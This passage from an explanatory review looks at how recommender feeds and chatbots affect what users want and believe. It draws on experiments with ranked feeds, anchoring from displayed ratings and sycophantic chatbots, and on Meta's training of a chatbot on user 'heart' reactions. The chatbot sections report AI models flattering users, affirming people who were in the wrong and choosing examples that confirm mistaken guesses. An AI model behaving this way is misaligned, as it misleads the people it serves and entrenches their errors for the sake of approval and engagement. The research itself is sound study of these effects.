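The photo comes first only if *w* is greater than 0.12. A company that sets *w* at 0.05 can truthfully say it ranks by survey answers, but the man will still see the quarrel first. Milli and colleagues say platforms still give engagement the dominant role, partly because survey answers are much rarer than clicks and so harder to predict.

A platform can change its ranking without asking each user what they want. An experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed and one that made toxic posts and very frequent posters less prominent (Northwestern University, 2026). The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. People saw less toxic content in the third feed and enjoyed the platform just as much. Milli and colleagues also cite a Twitter experiment in which moving hostile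 posts down the feed didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

These findings could be consistent with the losses from hiding toxic posts, because enjoyment, likes and shares can hold steady while people spend less time and see fewer ads. Moving a post down, unlike hiding it, also leaves it there for anyone who scrolls far enough.

### Can people say what they want?

All this assumes that people's answers are reliable. Economists have often trusted behaviour more, because people have nothing at stake when they answer, may not act as they say and may be trying to please whoever is asking. A Twitter user who enjoys angry politics might well tick "no" under an angry tweet because that seems more respectable.

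*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) agrees that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, but gives a psychological version of the objection to relying on stated preferences. People often know which of two dishes of nachos they prefer but not how they came to prefer it, so they can't reliably explain what they want more of. The article therefore rejects replacing behaviour with stated preferences and suggests using both. A system could combine people's clicks with their own reports and with signs of their state of mind, such as what they search for, the emotional tone of what they read and how fast they react, so a quick tap might count differently from a slow one.

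The objection carries less weight when people give something up to act on their answers. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment said that they wanted to use their phones less, but many also set limits that blocked their apps and were willing to give up money for the tool. Allcott and colleagues found that the people who most wanted such restrictions also tended to report a stronger wish to cut down and more signs of addiction. What people say about how long they want to spend therefore agrees fairly well with what they choose in advance. The evidence on what people want to see is weaker, and the nearest equivalent is the price they put on reading a hateful post.

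## Do recommender systems change what users want?

Most research comparing feeds with what people want treats those wants as fixed. In some experiments, researchers change what a system shows people and measure whether their tastes or opinions change. Showing people a rating for an item reliably shifts how they rate it a few minutes later. Political opinions changed in some experiments but not in others, and few researchers have followed people's tastes long enough to see a lasting change.

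### Ratings that pull other ratings

Many shops and streaming services show a predicted rating beside each item, such as four stars out of five. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments to test whether that number affects what people think of an item they have just tried. They suspected anchoring, a bias in which people's judgements stay too close to a number they have seen. A journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, followed in 2013.

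In the first experiment, 206 people watched a sitcom episode that was new to them. The researchers gave most of them a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars and said a recommender system had predicted they would give the episode that rating. The table shows the average rating people then gave.

| When people saw the number | Told 1.5 stars | Told 4.5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
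| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before, from a system described as being in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no number gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. The gap of 0.70 stars in the first row is about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The gap was about as large when people saw the number after the episode, so the number probably affected how they chose a rating more than how they watched. The smaller gap in the last row was not statistically significant, which suggests that people can resist a number they have reason to doubt.

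The second experiment used a real recommender, which predicted how 197 people would rate a show from their ratings of other shows. The researchers raised some predictions by 1.5 stars and lowered others by the same amount. Relative to the original predictions, people who saw a raised number rated their show 0.52 stars higher than those who saw a lowered one. Showing an unaltered prediction made no difference compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each extra star in the displayed prediction added about 0.35 stars to their own rating. Some people followed the prediction closely, while others ignored it or moved slightly the other way.

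Showing users their predicted ratings can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a man would give a film 3 stars if left alone, but the system predicts 4. If he doesn't see the prediction, the error is 1 star. If he does, he gives the film about 3.35, and the error falls by about a third, to 0.65, although the system has learned nothing about him. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. The system's next prediction is then based on the 3.35 as if it were his true opinion. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), review a decade of this work and report that none of seven ways of displaying a predicted rating removed its influence on users' ratings, although pictures had less influence than numbers.

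Anchoring also affects how much people will pay. In a later experiment, people heard samples of songs and named the price they would pay for each. According to the review, one extra star in the displayed rating raised that price by almost 20 per cent, while *Shawn Curley*, the Carlson School's page about one of the researchers, puts the increase at 10 to 15 per cent. Someone who valued a song at 50 cents would therefore pay 5 to 10 cents more. A shop could earn money from anchoring by inflating its predicted ratings, at least until customers stopped trusting them.

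It is less clear that anyone's taste changed. A person who gives a joke 3.35 stars instead of 3 may not find it any funnier. The song prices suggest that the predicted rating affects more than how people fill in a form, but a buyer may pay extra because he thinks the system has noticed something he missed. Most of the studies in the review measured people's responses immediately, so they can't show whether the buyer would still prefer the song a month later. The review also found that a list of recommended items didn't affect people's later ratings unless it displayed predicted ratings. Social media feeds rarely display them, so the anchoring experiments apply better to shops than to the man's video app.

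There is little evidence about tastes over longer periods. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* cites a 2014 study by Nguyen and others, in which a film site's recommendations became narrower over time, though people who watched the recommended films had a good experience. Narrower recommendations don't mean that users' tastes have narrowed. Porcaro and others came closer to testing tastes in a study published in 2024. For 12 weeks, they gave 110 people daily recommendations of electronic music, which the participants mostly didn't know or like, and found signs that varied recommendations made them more open to it. However, the group was small and the study covered only one kind of music.

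### Switching a ranked feed off

Most of the large experiments have measured political attitudes. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to newest-first ones. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, covers three months and about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

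The change of feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms and had a large effect on what they saw. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

Other experiments from the same collaboration between Meta and independent academics had similar results. Reducing posts from like-minded sources didn't change people's political attitudes, and neither did removing reshared posts, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess. Garcia's commentary on the experiments, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (2023), concludes that they show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds.

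Ranking therefore increased the time users spent on Meta's platforms without a detectable effect on their politics. If it did so by exploiting a bias, it didn't need to change anyone's political attitudes first.

### Switching it on

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its ranked feed or its newest-first feed and paid them to use that feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Roughly a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the newest-first feed beforehand, so the researchers could compare the effect of switching ranking on for these people with the effect of switching it off for the rest.

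| Outcome (change in SD) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

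The changes in the first column are all statistically significant except the zero in the last row, and those in the second column are not. The shifts are small. If the answers followed a bell curve, there would be a 53 to 54 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who had switched ranking on was more conservative than a randomly chosen person who had kept the newest-first feed. On the simplest measure of views about Trump, 25 per cent of those who had switched ranking on called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

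The ranked feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the newest-first feed, and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. About 12 per cent then followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who had kept the newest-first feed. If the people who switched had gone back, their newest-first feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the other group's.

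Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching ranking off had no effect. Someone who finds an activist through the ranked feed and follows him will keep seeing his posts after ranking is switched off. This would be a lasting effect on the user, but it may reflect inertia as much as taste, because a follow stays in place until the user removes it. The evidence on followed accounts also comes from fewer people, since only about half of the participants let the researchers see whom they followed.

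### Slanted videos and hostile posts

The two tests of ranked feeds changed many things at once, because a newest-first feed differs from a ranked one in topics, authors and tone. Experiments published in 2025 made a more specific change.

Liu and others built a video site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about political issues such as the minimum wage. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total, some participants got balanced recommendations and others got ones slanted towards one side. Even strong slants had little effect on people's opinions about policy, and the researchers found no consistent pattern. But people used the site only briefly, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of watching slanted videos every evening for a year.

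Piccardi and others reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or anti-democratic attitudes, then moved these posts up the feed for some people and down for others. Those who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Likes and reposts didn't change significantly.

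This result seems at odds with the 2023 experiment, in which seven weeks of X's own ranking had no measurable effect on hostility to the other party. Gauthier and colleagues note the contrast and point out that they tested the feed X had designed, whereas the later researchers designed their own. An experiment that moves only hostile posts and then measures hostility has a better chance of finding an effect than one that replaces the whole feed. The later experiment shows that a company could change people's feelings by changing its ranking, but not how much its existing ranking has already changed them.

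### Why the results differ

The explanation based on followed accounts fits the experiments at Meta, whose participants had mostly used ranked feeds for years. If ranking had already influenced whom they followed and what they believed, three months without it might not have undone that. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who stop using a platform also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, it reduced reported support for Trump, although that effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

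Another possible explanation is that people on X's newest-first feed may have been unusual, since they had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers found that these differences didn't account for the result, but they couldn't measure traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to losing it. The platforms also differed. A ranking that favours one side can move the average opinion, while one that promotes both sides might push people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

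Duration alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the ten-day experiment found an effect on hostility and the three-month one didn't. But all of the experiments could have missed slow changes. Suppose ranking moves an attitude by 0.02 SD every three months. Few experiments would detect that, yet the change would reach 0.4 SD after five years if it kept accumulating. It might equally level off after the first few months, or other influences might cancel it out.

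The results also depend on what researchers measure. Someone who has just seen a sitcom for the first time has no settled opinion of it, so a number on the screen can easily affect his rating, but he may have supported the same party for 30 years. Opinions about current events probably fall in between. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of the X experiment, suggests that such opinions shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. We can therefore learn little from a null result on party loyalty about whether a feed can give someone a taste for cooking videos or watching strangers argue, which the large experiments at Meta and X didn't test.

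People with firm views may also be harder to persuade, particularly if the feed promotes opposing ones. On X, almost all the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The Meta experiments took place around a presidential election, when many people had probably already made up their minds and were hearing the same arguments from television, friends and family.

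### What a null result can show

Failing to find an effect is informative only if the experiment could have found one. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with two equal groups of *n* people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of

4/√*n* standard deviations.

With 1,000 people in each group, the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is about 0.13 SD, slightly more than the overall shift in attitudes on X. With 10,000 in each, it is 0.04 SD. Researchers can detect somewhat smaller effects by adjusting for what each person thought at the start. A small experiment that finds no effect may have missed one as large as the shift on X.

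Switching X's ranking off had no statistically significant effect on users' attitudes. The published figures imply that the effect on all attitudes to policy and news was probably between −0.03 and +0.06 SD. If switching ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on, the result would have been about −0.12 SD, well outside this range. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that seven weeks without ranking didn't reverse a shift of that size. It doesn't show that ranking had never affected these users, because an effect that had already lasted for years would produce the same result.

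Even a precise null result applies only to the comparison the researchers made. People given newest-first feeds on Facebook still had the same friends and pages. Their friends still had ranked feeds, and politicians and journalists still wrote posts that would do well in them. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't show what would happen if a platform stopped ranking posts for everyone.

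Unchanged attitudes fit the economists' picture of users whose biases stay much as they are, but political attitudes aren't necessarily biases, even when they are stable. Their stability also doesn't show that the company kept them stable. If Facebook's ranking had been holding people's opinions in place, the opinions of the group that had it switched off should have begun to drift away from those of the other group. The researchers detected no such gap, so as far as they could tell, the ranking neither changed people's attitudes during those three months nor kept them from changing.

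The experiments also can't show that Meta profited from users' attitudes staying stable. Without ranking, users spent less time on the platforms, so ranking was valuable to the company. But users' attitudes were about the same with and without it, so a difference in attitudes can't explain the difference in time.

### Changed preferences and company revenue

To find out whether companies profit from changing what users want, researchers would have to measure both lasting changes in preferences and what the company earns from the users who changed. No published experiment seems to have done this. The song experiment measured prices but not lasting tastes. The Meta experiments measured time spent but found no change in attitudes that researchers could put a value on.

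The X experiment came closest, because opinions and engagement both changed. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 82 per cent said they were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who kept the newest-first feed. These figures are self-reported, and are a poor substitute for records of who stayed or how many ads they saw. The ranked feed also contained more entertainment and far more popular posts, which may have brought people back regardless of any change in their politics.

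Switching ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 SD, while switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06 SD. The company might therefore keep part of its gain after switching ranking off, which could happen if people stayed active because of the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ in size, and they come from different kinds of user.

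A platform could test whether changing users' tastes makes it more money. It could give one group a ranked feed and another a newest-first feed for several months, then give everybody the same feed for a year, much as Google did with its search ads. If the first group still had different tastes, the company could see whether its members stayed longer or brought in more advertising revenue than the second group. Any such gain might also come from a stronger habit of opening the app, so the platform could add a third group, whose ranked feed was equally engaging but limited to subjects they already liked. The difference between the two ranked groups would then roughly measure the extra profit from the new tastes.

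## What do agreeable chatbots do to their users' errors?

A feed affects its users mainly by choosing what they see. A chatbot can also respond to a mistake directly, because users often tell it what they think and ask whether they are right. If a man blames his sister for a quarrel, the chatbot can agree with him or ask how she saw it. Chatbots made people surer of wrong guesses in some experiments, but improved people's decisions or talked them out of conspiracy theories in others. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different kinds of mistake and compared the chatbots with different alternatives.

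### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They measured how often replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear view. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was higher by 48, which appears to mean percentage points.

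The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed them in 51 per cent of cases. For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the user 47 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

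In one case that The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply from the forum's readers was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. The reply from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. The forum's readers had also heard only one side of each story, so missing information doesn't explain why the models' replies were kinder.

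### What agreement does in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the person but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm the user, about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove.

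| Affirming reply compared with critical reply (7-point scales) | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far people felt in the right | +2.0 (62%) | +1.5 (43%) | +1.0 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.5 (28%) | −1.0 (21%) | −0.5 (10%) |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dilemma. Three quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an affirming one.

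A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to these judgements, and nor did telling people that the reply came from a person instead of an AI. People trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it, but it swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI, so labelling replies as AI-generated is unlikely to protect them. The effects were larger among people who thought their adviser was objective. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "fair" or "honest", so they were naive about its flattery in the sense used earlier.

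The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without advice, so the affirming replies may have made people surer of themselves, or the critical ones may have made them less sure. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement, so a neutral chatbot may not be a reliable baseline.

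A company whose chatbot agrees with users may be deepening their errors or leaving them uncorrected. The chatbot deepens a man's error if its agreement makes him surer that his sister is to blame. If he would have been just as sure without that agreement, the chatbot has left uncorrected an error that a more critical one might have reduced.

### Three weeks of agreement

Friends and relatives can correct a mistake that a chatbot has let pass, if people still consult them. Ibrahim and colleagues studied how an agreeable chatbot affects those relationships. They found that people look for understanding and recognition more from those close to them than from AI. Another group discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one got higher ratings for understanding and recognition, but not for practical advice. In a further experiment, people who had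 just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had discussed the problem enough.

The researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks, randomly assigning each to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

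By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users also rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both differences are small, at about 0.2 SD. The time they spent with other people didn't change significantly.

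Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the sycophantic chatbot seemed to understand users almost as well as other people did. Participants felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points when it was neutral but only 0.13 when it was sycophantic. The researchers didn't separately vary how understood participants felt, so this explanation rests on a statistical analysis of their answers.

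There was less evidence of distorted judgement over the three weeks. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one didn't significantly change how willing people were to admit they might be wrong, and it didn't make them more certain of their views. Its users were more certain than users of the challenging chatbot, which again suggests that some of the difference arises because criticism makes people doubt themselves. But they reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which was more self-centred than the other chatbots' advice.

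### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can make someone more confident in a wrong idea without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence he receives but assumes it is a fair sample of the world, when the chatbot has actually chosen examples that fit his latest guess.

Suppose that a man sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. He thinks it equally likely that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers". The second is correct, and only one in ten of the sequences it produces happens to rise by two. He guesses the first rule, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. This would be certain under his rule but has only a one in ten chance under the other, so his confidence rises from 50 per cent to

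0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

Another such example raises his confidence to 99 per cent. A fair sample would have had a nine in ten chance of refuting his guess straight away.

Now suppose that many people start with the same beliefs, and half of them guess each rule. The half who guess wrongly become 91 per cent sure of the wrong rule. Among those who guess correctly, nine in ten see a sequence that rules the wrong one out, and the tenth sees a sequence that rises by two and becomes 91 per cent sure of it. Average confidence in the wrong rule is therefore (91 + 9)/2 = 50 per cent, as it was at the start. Batista and Griffiths prove that this always happens. If *h* is any possible rule, *d*₀ what people knew at first and *d*₁ the chatbot's example, then on average

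E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The examples depend on a person's guess, not on the truth, so they can't bring people as a group closer to the truth. But each person who keeps the same guess becomes more confident in it. In Biechy and colleagues' confirmation trap, a user fails to notice evidence against his belief, whereas here he never receives that evidence.

The researchers tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1, using a version of a classic puzzle in which the rule was "all even numbers". Over three rounds, each person saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right.

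| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had almost the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Random examples helped five times as many people find the rule, and made the rest far less sure of their wrong guesses. More people dropped out of the random group than from the others, with 16 per cent giving no final confidence rating. Even if they had all failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about a quarter.

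Flattery seems to matter less here than the choice of examples. When the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but not told how to choose sequences, 11.8 per cent of people found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the ordinary chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for an example of it, so its choice of examples may not have been an attempt to please. A more helpful chatbot would have to offer a test that the user hadn't asked for. The puzzle was abstract and the stakes were low, so the effect may be larger or smaller for beliefs people care about.

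### When an agreeable chatbot improves decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a chatbot, compared with not talking to one, moved people away from their first inclinations. The 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to save. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to their decision.

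The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic chatbot. Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a high answer ended up about 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards a low one. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one by 0.03, which is not statistically significant.

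The ordinary chatbot seems to have made people's responses more alike in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was clear in only about ten of them. It seemed to make responses less alike in only one task, deciding what to pay for coffee. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to make people's responses less alike.

Mostly supportive advice can still change someone's mind. In an invented example, a woman leaning towards a risky investment has thought of three reasons for it and none against. The chatbot repeats her three reasons and adds two more for the investment and three against. Five of its eight reasons (62.5 per cent) support the investment, but three of the five that are new to her are against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this as one explanation. They also suggest that people may discount the chatbot's flattery, or listen more willingly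 to an adviser who is pleasant to them.

Two people may have good reasons to save different amounts, so moving their choices closer together doesn't necessarily correct an error. Tasks with a right answer give better evidence of correction, and in those the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD. It also made people more certain, both in these tasks and in ones that depend on taste. In the number puzzle, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy, so users can't tell from feeling surer whether the chatbot has helped them.

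### How both results can hold

Suppose a man in a quarrel rates how right he is at 5 out of 7 before asking for advice. An agreeable chatbot that mentions one or two points on the other side lowers his rating to 4.8, and a critical one lowers it to 3.8. Cheng and colleagues would compare the two chatbots and find that the agreeable one leaves his rating a point higher. Conlon and Schwardmann would compare the agreeable chatbot with no chatbot and find that it lowers his rating slightly. These numbers are invented, and nobody has run both comparisons on the same quarrels.

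The two studies agree where they make the same kind of comparison. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot left people's decisions 0.18 SD further apart than the ordinary one did. The more sycophantic chatbot therefore corrected people's errors less, even though the ordinary chatbot's advice was useful overall.

The effect probably also depends on the kind of problem. A chatbot can have better information than its user about tax or probability, but in a family quarrel it has only the user's account. People also have more pride at stake when the question is whether they behaved badly. For their imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues chose cases where most people blamed the user but GPT-4o didn't, so agreement was likely to be wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann took all their tasks from an existing collection, which gives a better idea of an average economic decision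 but leaves out most of what people confide in a chatbot. They acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved.

### Do users want more agreement?

A chatbot's agreement benefits the company if it keeps people coming back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more and said they were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. They said this after one exchange, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone returned, so this doesn't show a 13 per cent gain in retention.

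People's choices between chatbots are somewhat stronger evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots and pick the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected if people had chosen at random. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but not that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

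The three-week trial required people to come back, and about 84 per cent of those with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations. The dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. This is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring whether users return, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers paid people to finish.

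Other results suggest that users like the present level of agreement but don't want more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss public policy with it. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the most sycophantic one 9 per cent. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, however, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, by the rule of thumb given earlier.

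Conlon and Schwardmann had more data and gave people a small stake in their answers. After each conversation, people said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that the researchers would act on the choice for one participant in a hundred. About 65 per cent said yes. Extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, which is only weak evidence of a fall, and people found the chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They preferred the newer of the two models in the experiment by a larger margin, 5.6 points. They were also more likely to ask for a chatbot's help with tasks where they later found it useful, and less likely to ask for help with moral tasks.

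If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, a company gains little by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but it may lose some approval from users by making it more critical. The company would then have an incentive to leave users' errors as they are. Ibrahim and colleagues' result fits this account, because they removed affirming language from their neutral chatbot, making it less agreeable than the products people are used to.

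Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering one. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. (OpenAI withdrew one unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.) The survey covers only first replies to the experiment's own tasks, so models could still have become more or less willing to take a user's side in a quarrel.

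### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also change long-held beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, with unusually large effects of 0.79 and 1.15 SD. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the experiment with 2,193 new participants to find out why the conversations work.

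Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model summarised the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued against it with evidence addressing those reasons. The researchers removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Confidence still fell when they told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, or told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. The fall was substantially smaller only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

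In one of the two new experiments, some people talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, so the researchers could check that belief wouldn't fall as much just from being rated a second time. The same three researchers ran the replication, so it isn't independent, and they measured belief straight after the conversation.

These chatbots were told to disagree, so the result shows what a company could do but doesn't establish how its product responds when a user brings up a conspiracy theory unprompted. It weakens one excuse for agreeableness, since the correction worked without a warm or neutral-seeming conversation. But Costello and colleagues studied belief, and a company would also want to know whether users came back after being corrected.

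### Which errors last, and for how long

Chatbots seem best at correcting errors that come from missing facts or neglected considerations, as with the tax bill or a conspiracy theory. They correct less when the user's own account or guess determines what the chatbot talks about. The man who blames his sister gets a reply based on his version of events, and the puzzle-solver gets more examples of the rule he already has in mind.

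There is less evidence that agreeable chatbots deepen errors. In the number puzzle, people using an ordinary chatbot became about 5 points more confident, though 94 per cent of them failed to find the rule. Their confidence rose within a few minutes, and nobody checked whether the rise lasted to the next day. The quarrel experiments show that people are more confident after a chatbot agrees with them than after it criticises them, but don't show that agreement makes them more confident than they would have been without a chatbot.

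Repeated use might make an error grow in ways that one conversation can't. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot, published in 2025, in which feedback loops between people and AI altered people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements. Suppose, for example, that 55 people in 100 mistake a harmless remark for a hostile one. A system that learns to give the most common answer will call the remark hostile every time, and people who consult it may then make the mistake more often. Those who don't realise that the system can influence them are less likely to resist.

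The longest experiment described here in which people kept talking to the same chatbot lasted three weeks, and that chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Commercial chatbots increasingly remember their users, which could make them better at correcting a recurring mistake or at agreeing with it. The experiments are also too small to reliably detect rare harms. Cheng and colleagues mention cases that link sycophantic AI to delusions, self-harm and suicide. If such harm affected one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,364 people would probably include no cases, but a product with a billion users would have 100,000.

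## Do AI companies train chatbots to raise engagement?

In most of those experiments, researchers made a chatbot more or less agreeable by changing its instructions. Companies also shape their chatbots through training, so a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on what its company rewards. Meta's staff have described in detail one project that trained a chatbot to win more positive reactions and another that aimed to raise engagement. OpenAI has explained how training on users' feedback helped make ChatGPT too agreeable.

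### Training a chatbot to win hearts

Companies usually train chatbots with the help of paid annotators, who judge replies by written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also used reactions from users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. Users can mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, or with a thumbs up or down.

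The researchers first checked which reactions correlated with retention, defined here as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for how many messages the user sent on that first day and how often the user asked for images.

| Reaction on the first day | Change in the odds of staying, per 10 percentage points more replies with that reaction |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
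| Thumb up | +5% |
| Thumb down | −7% |

They chose hearts, which had the strongest positive link with retention, were common enough to train on and were easy to interpret. The link is weaker than it looks. If 30 new users in 100 would normally stay, raising the odds by 8 per cent means that between 31 and 32 do. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies that get hearts would also be very large, since only about one reply in a thousand gets one. And people who like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back, without one causing the other.

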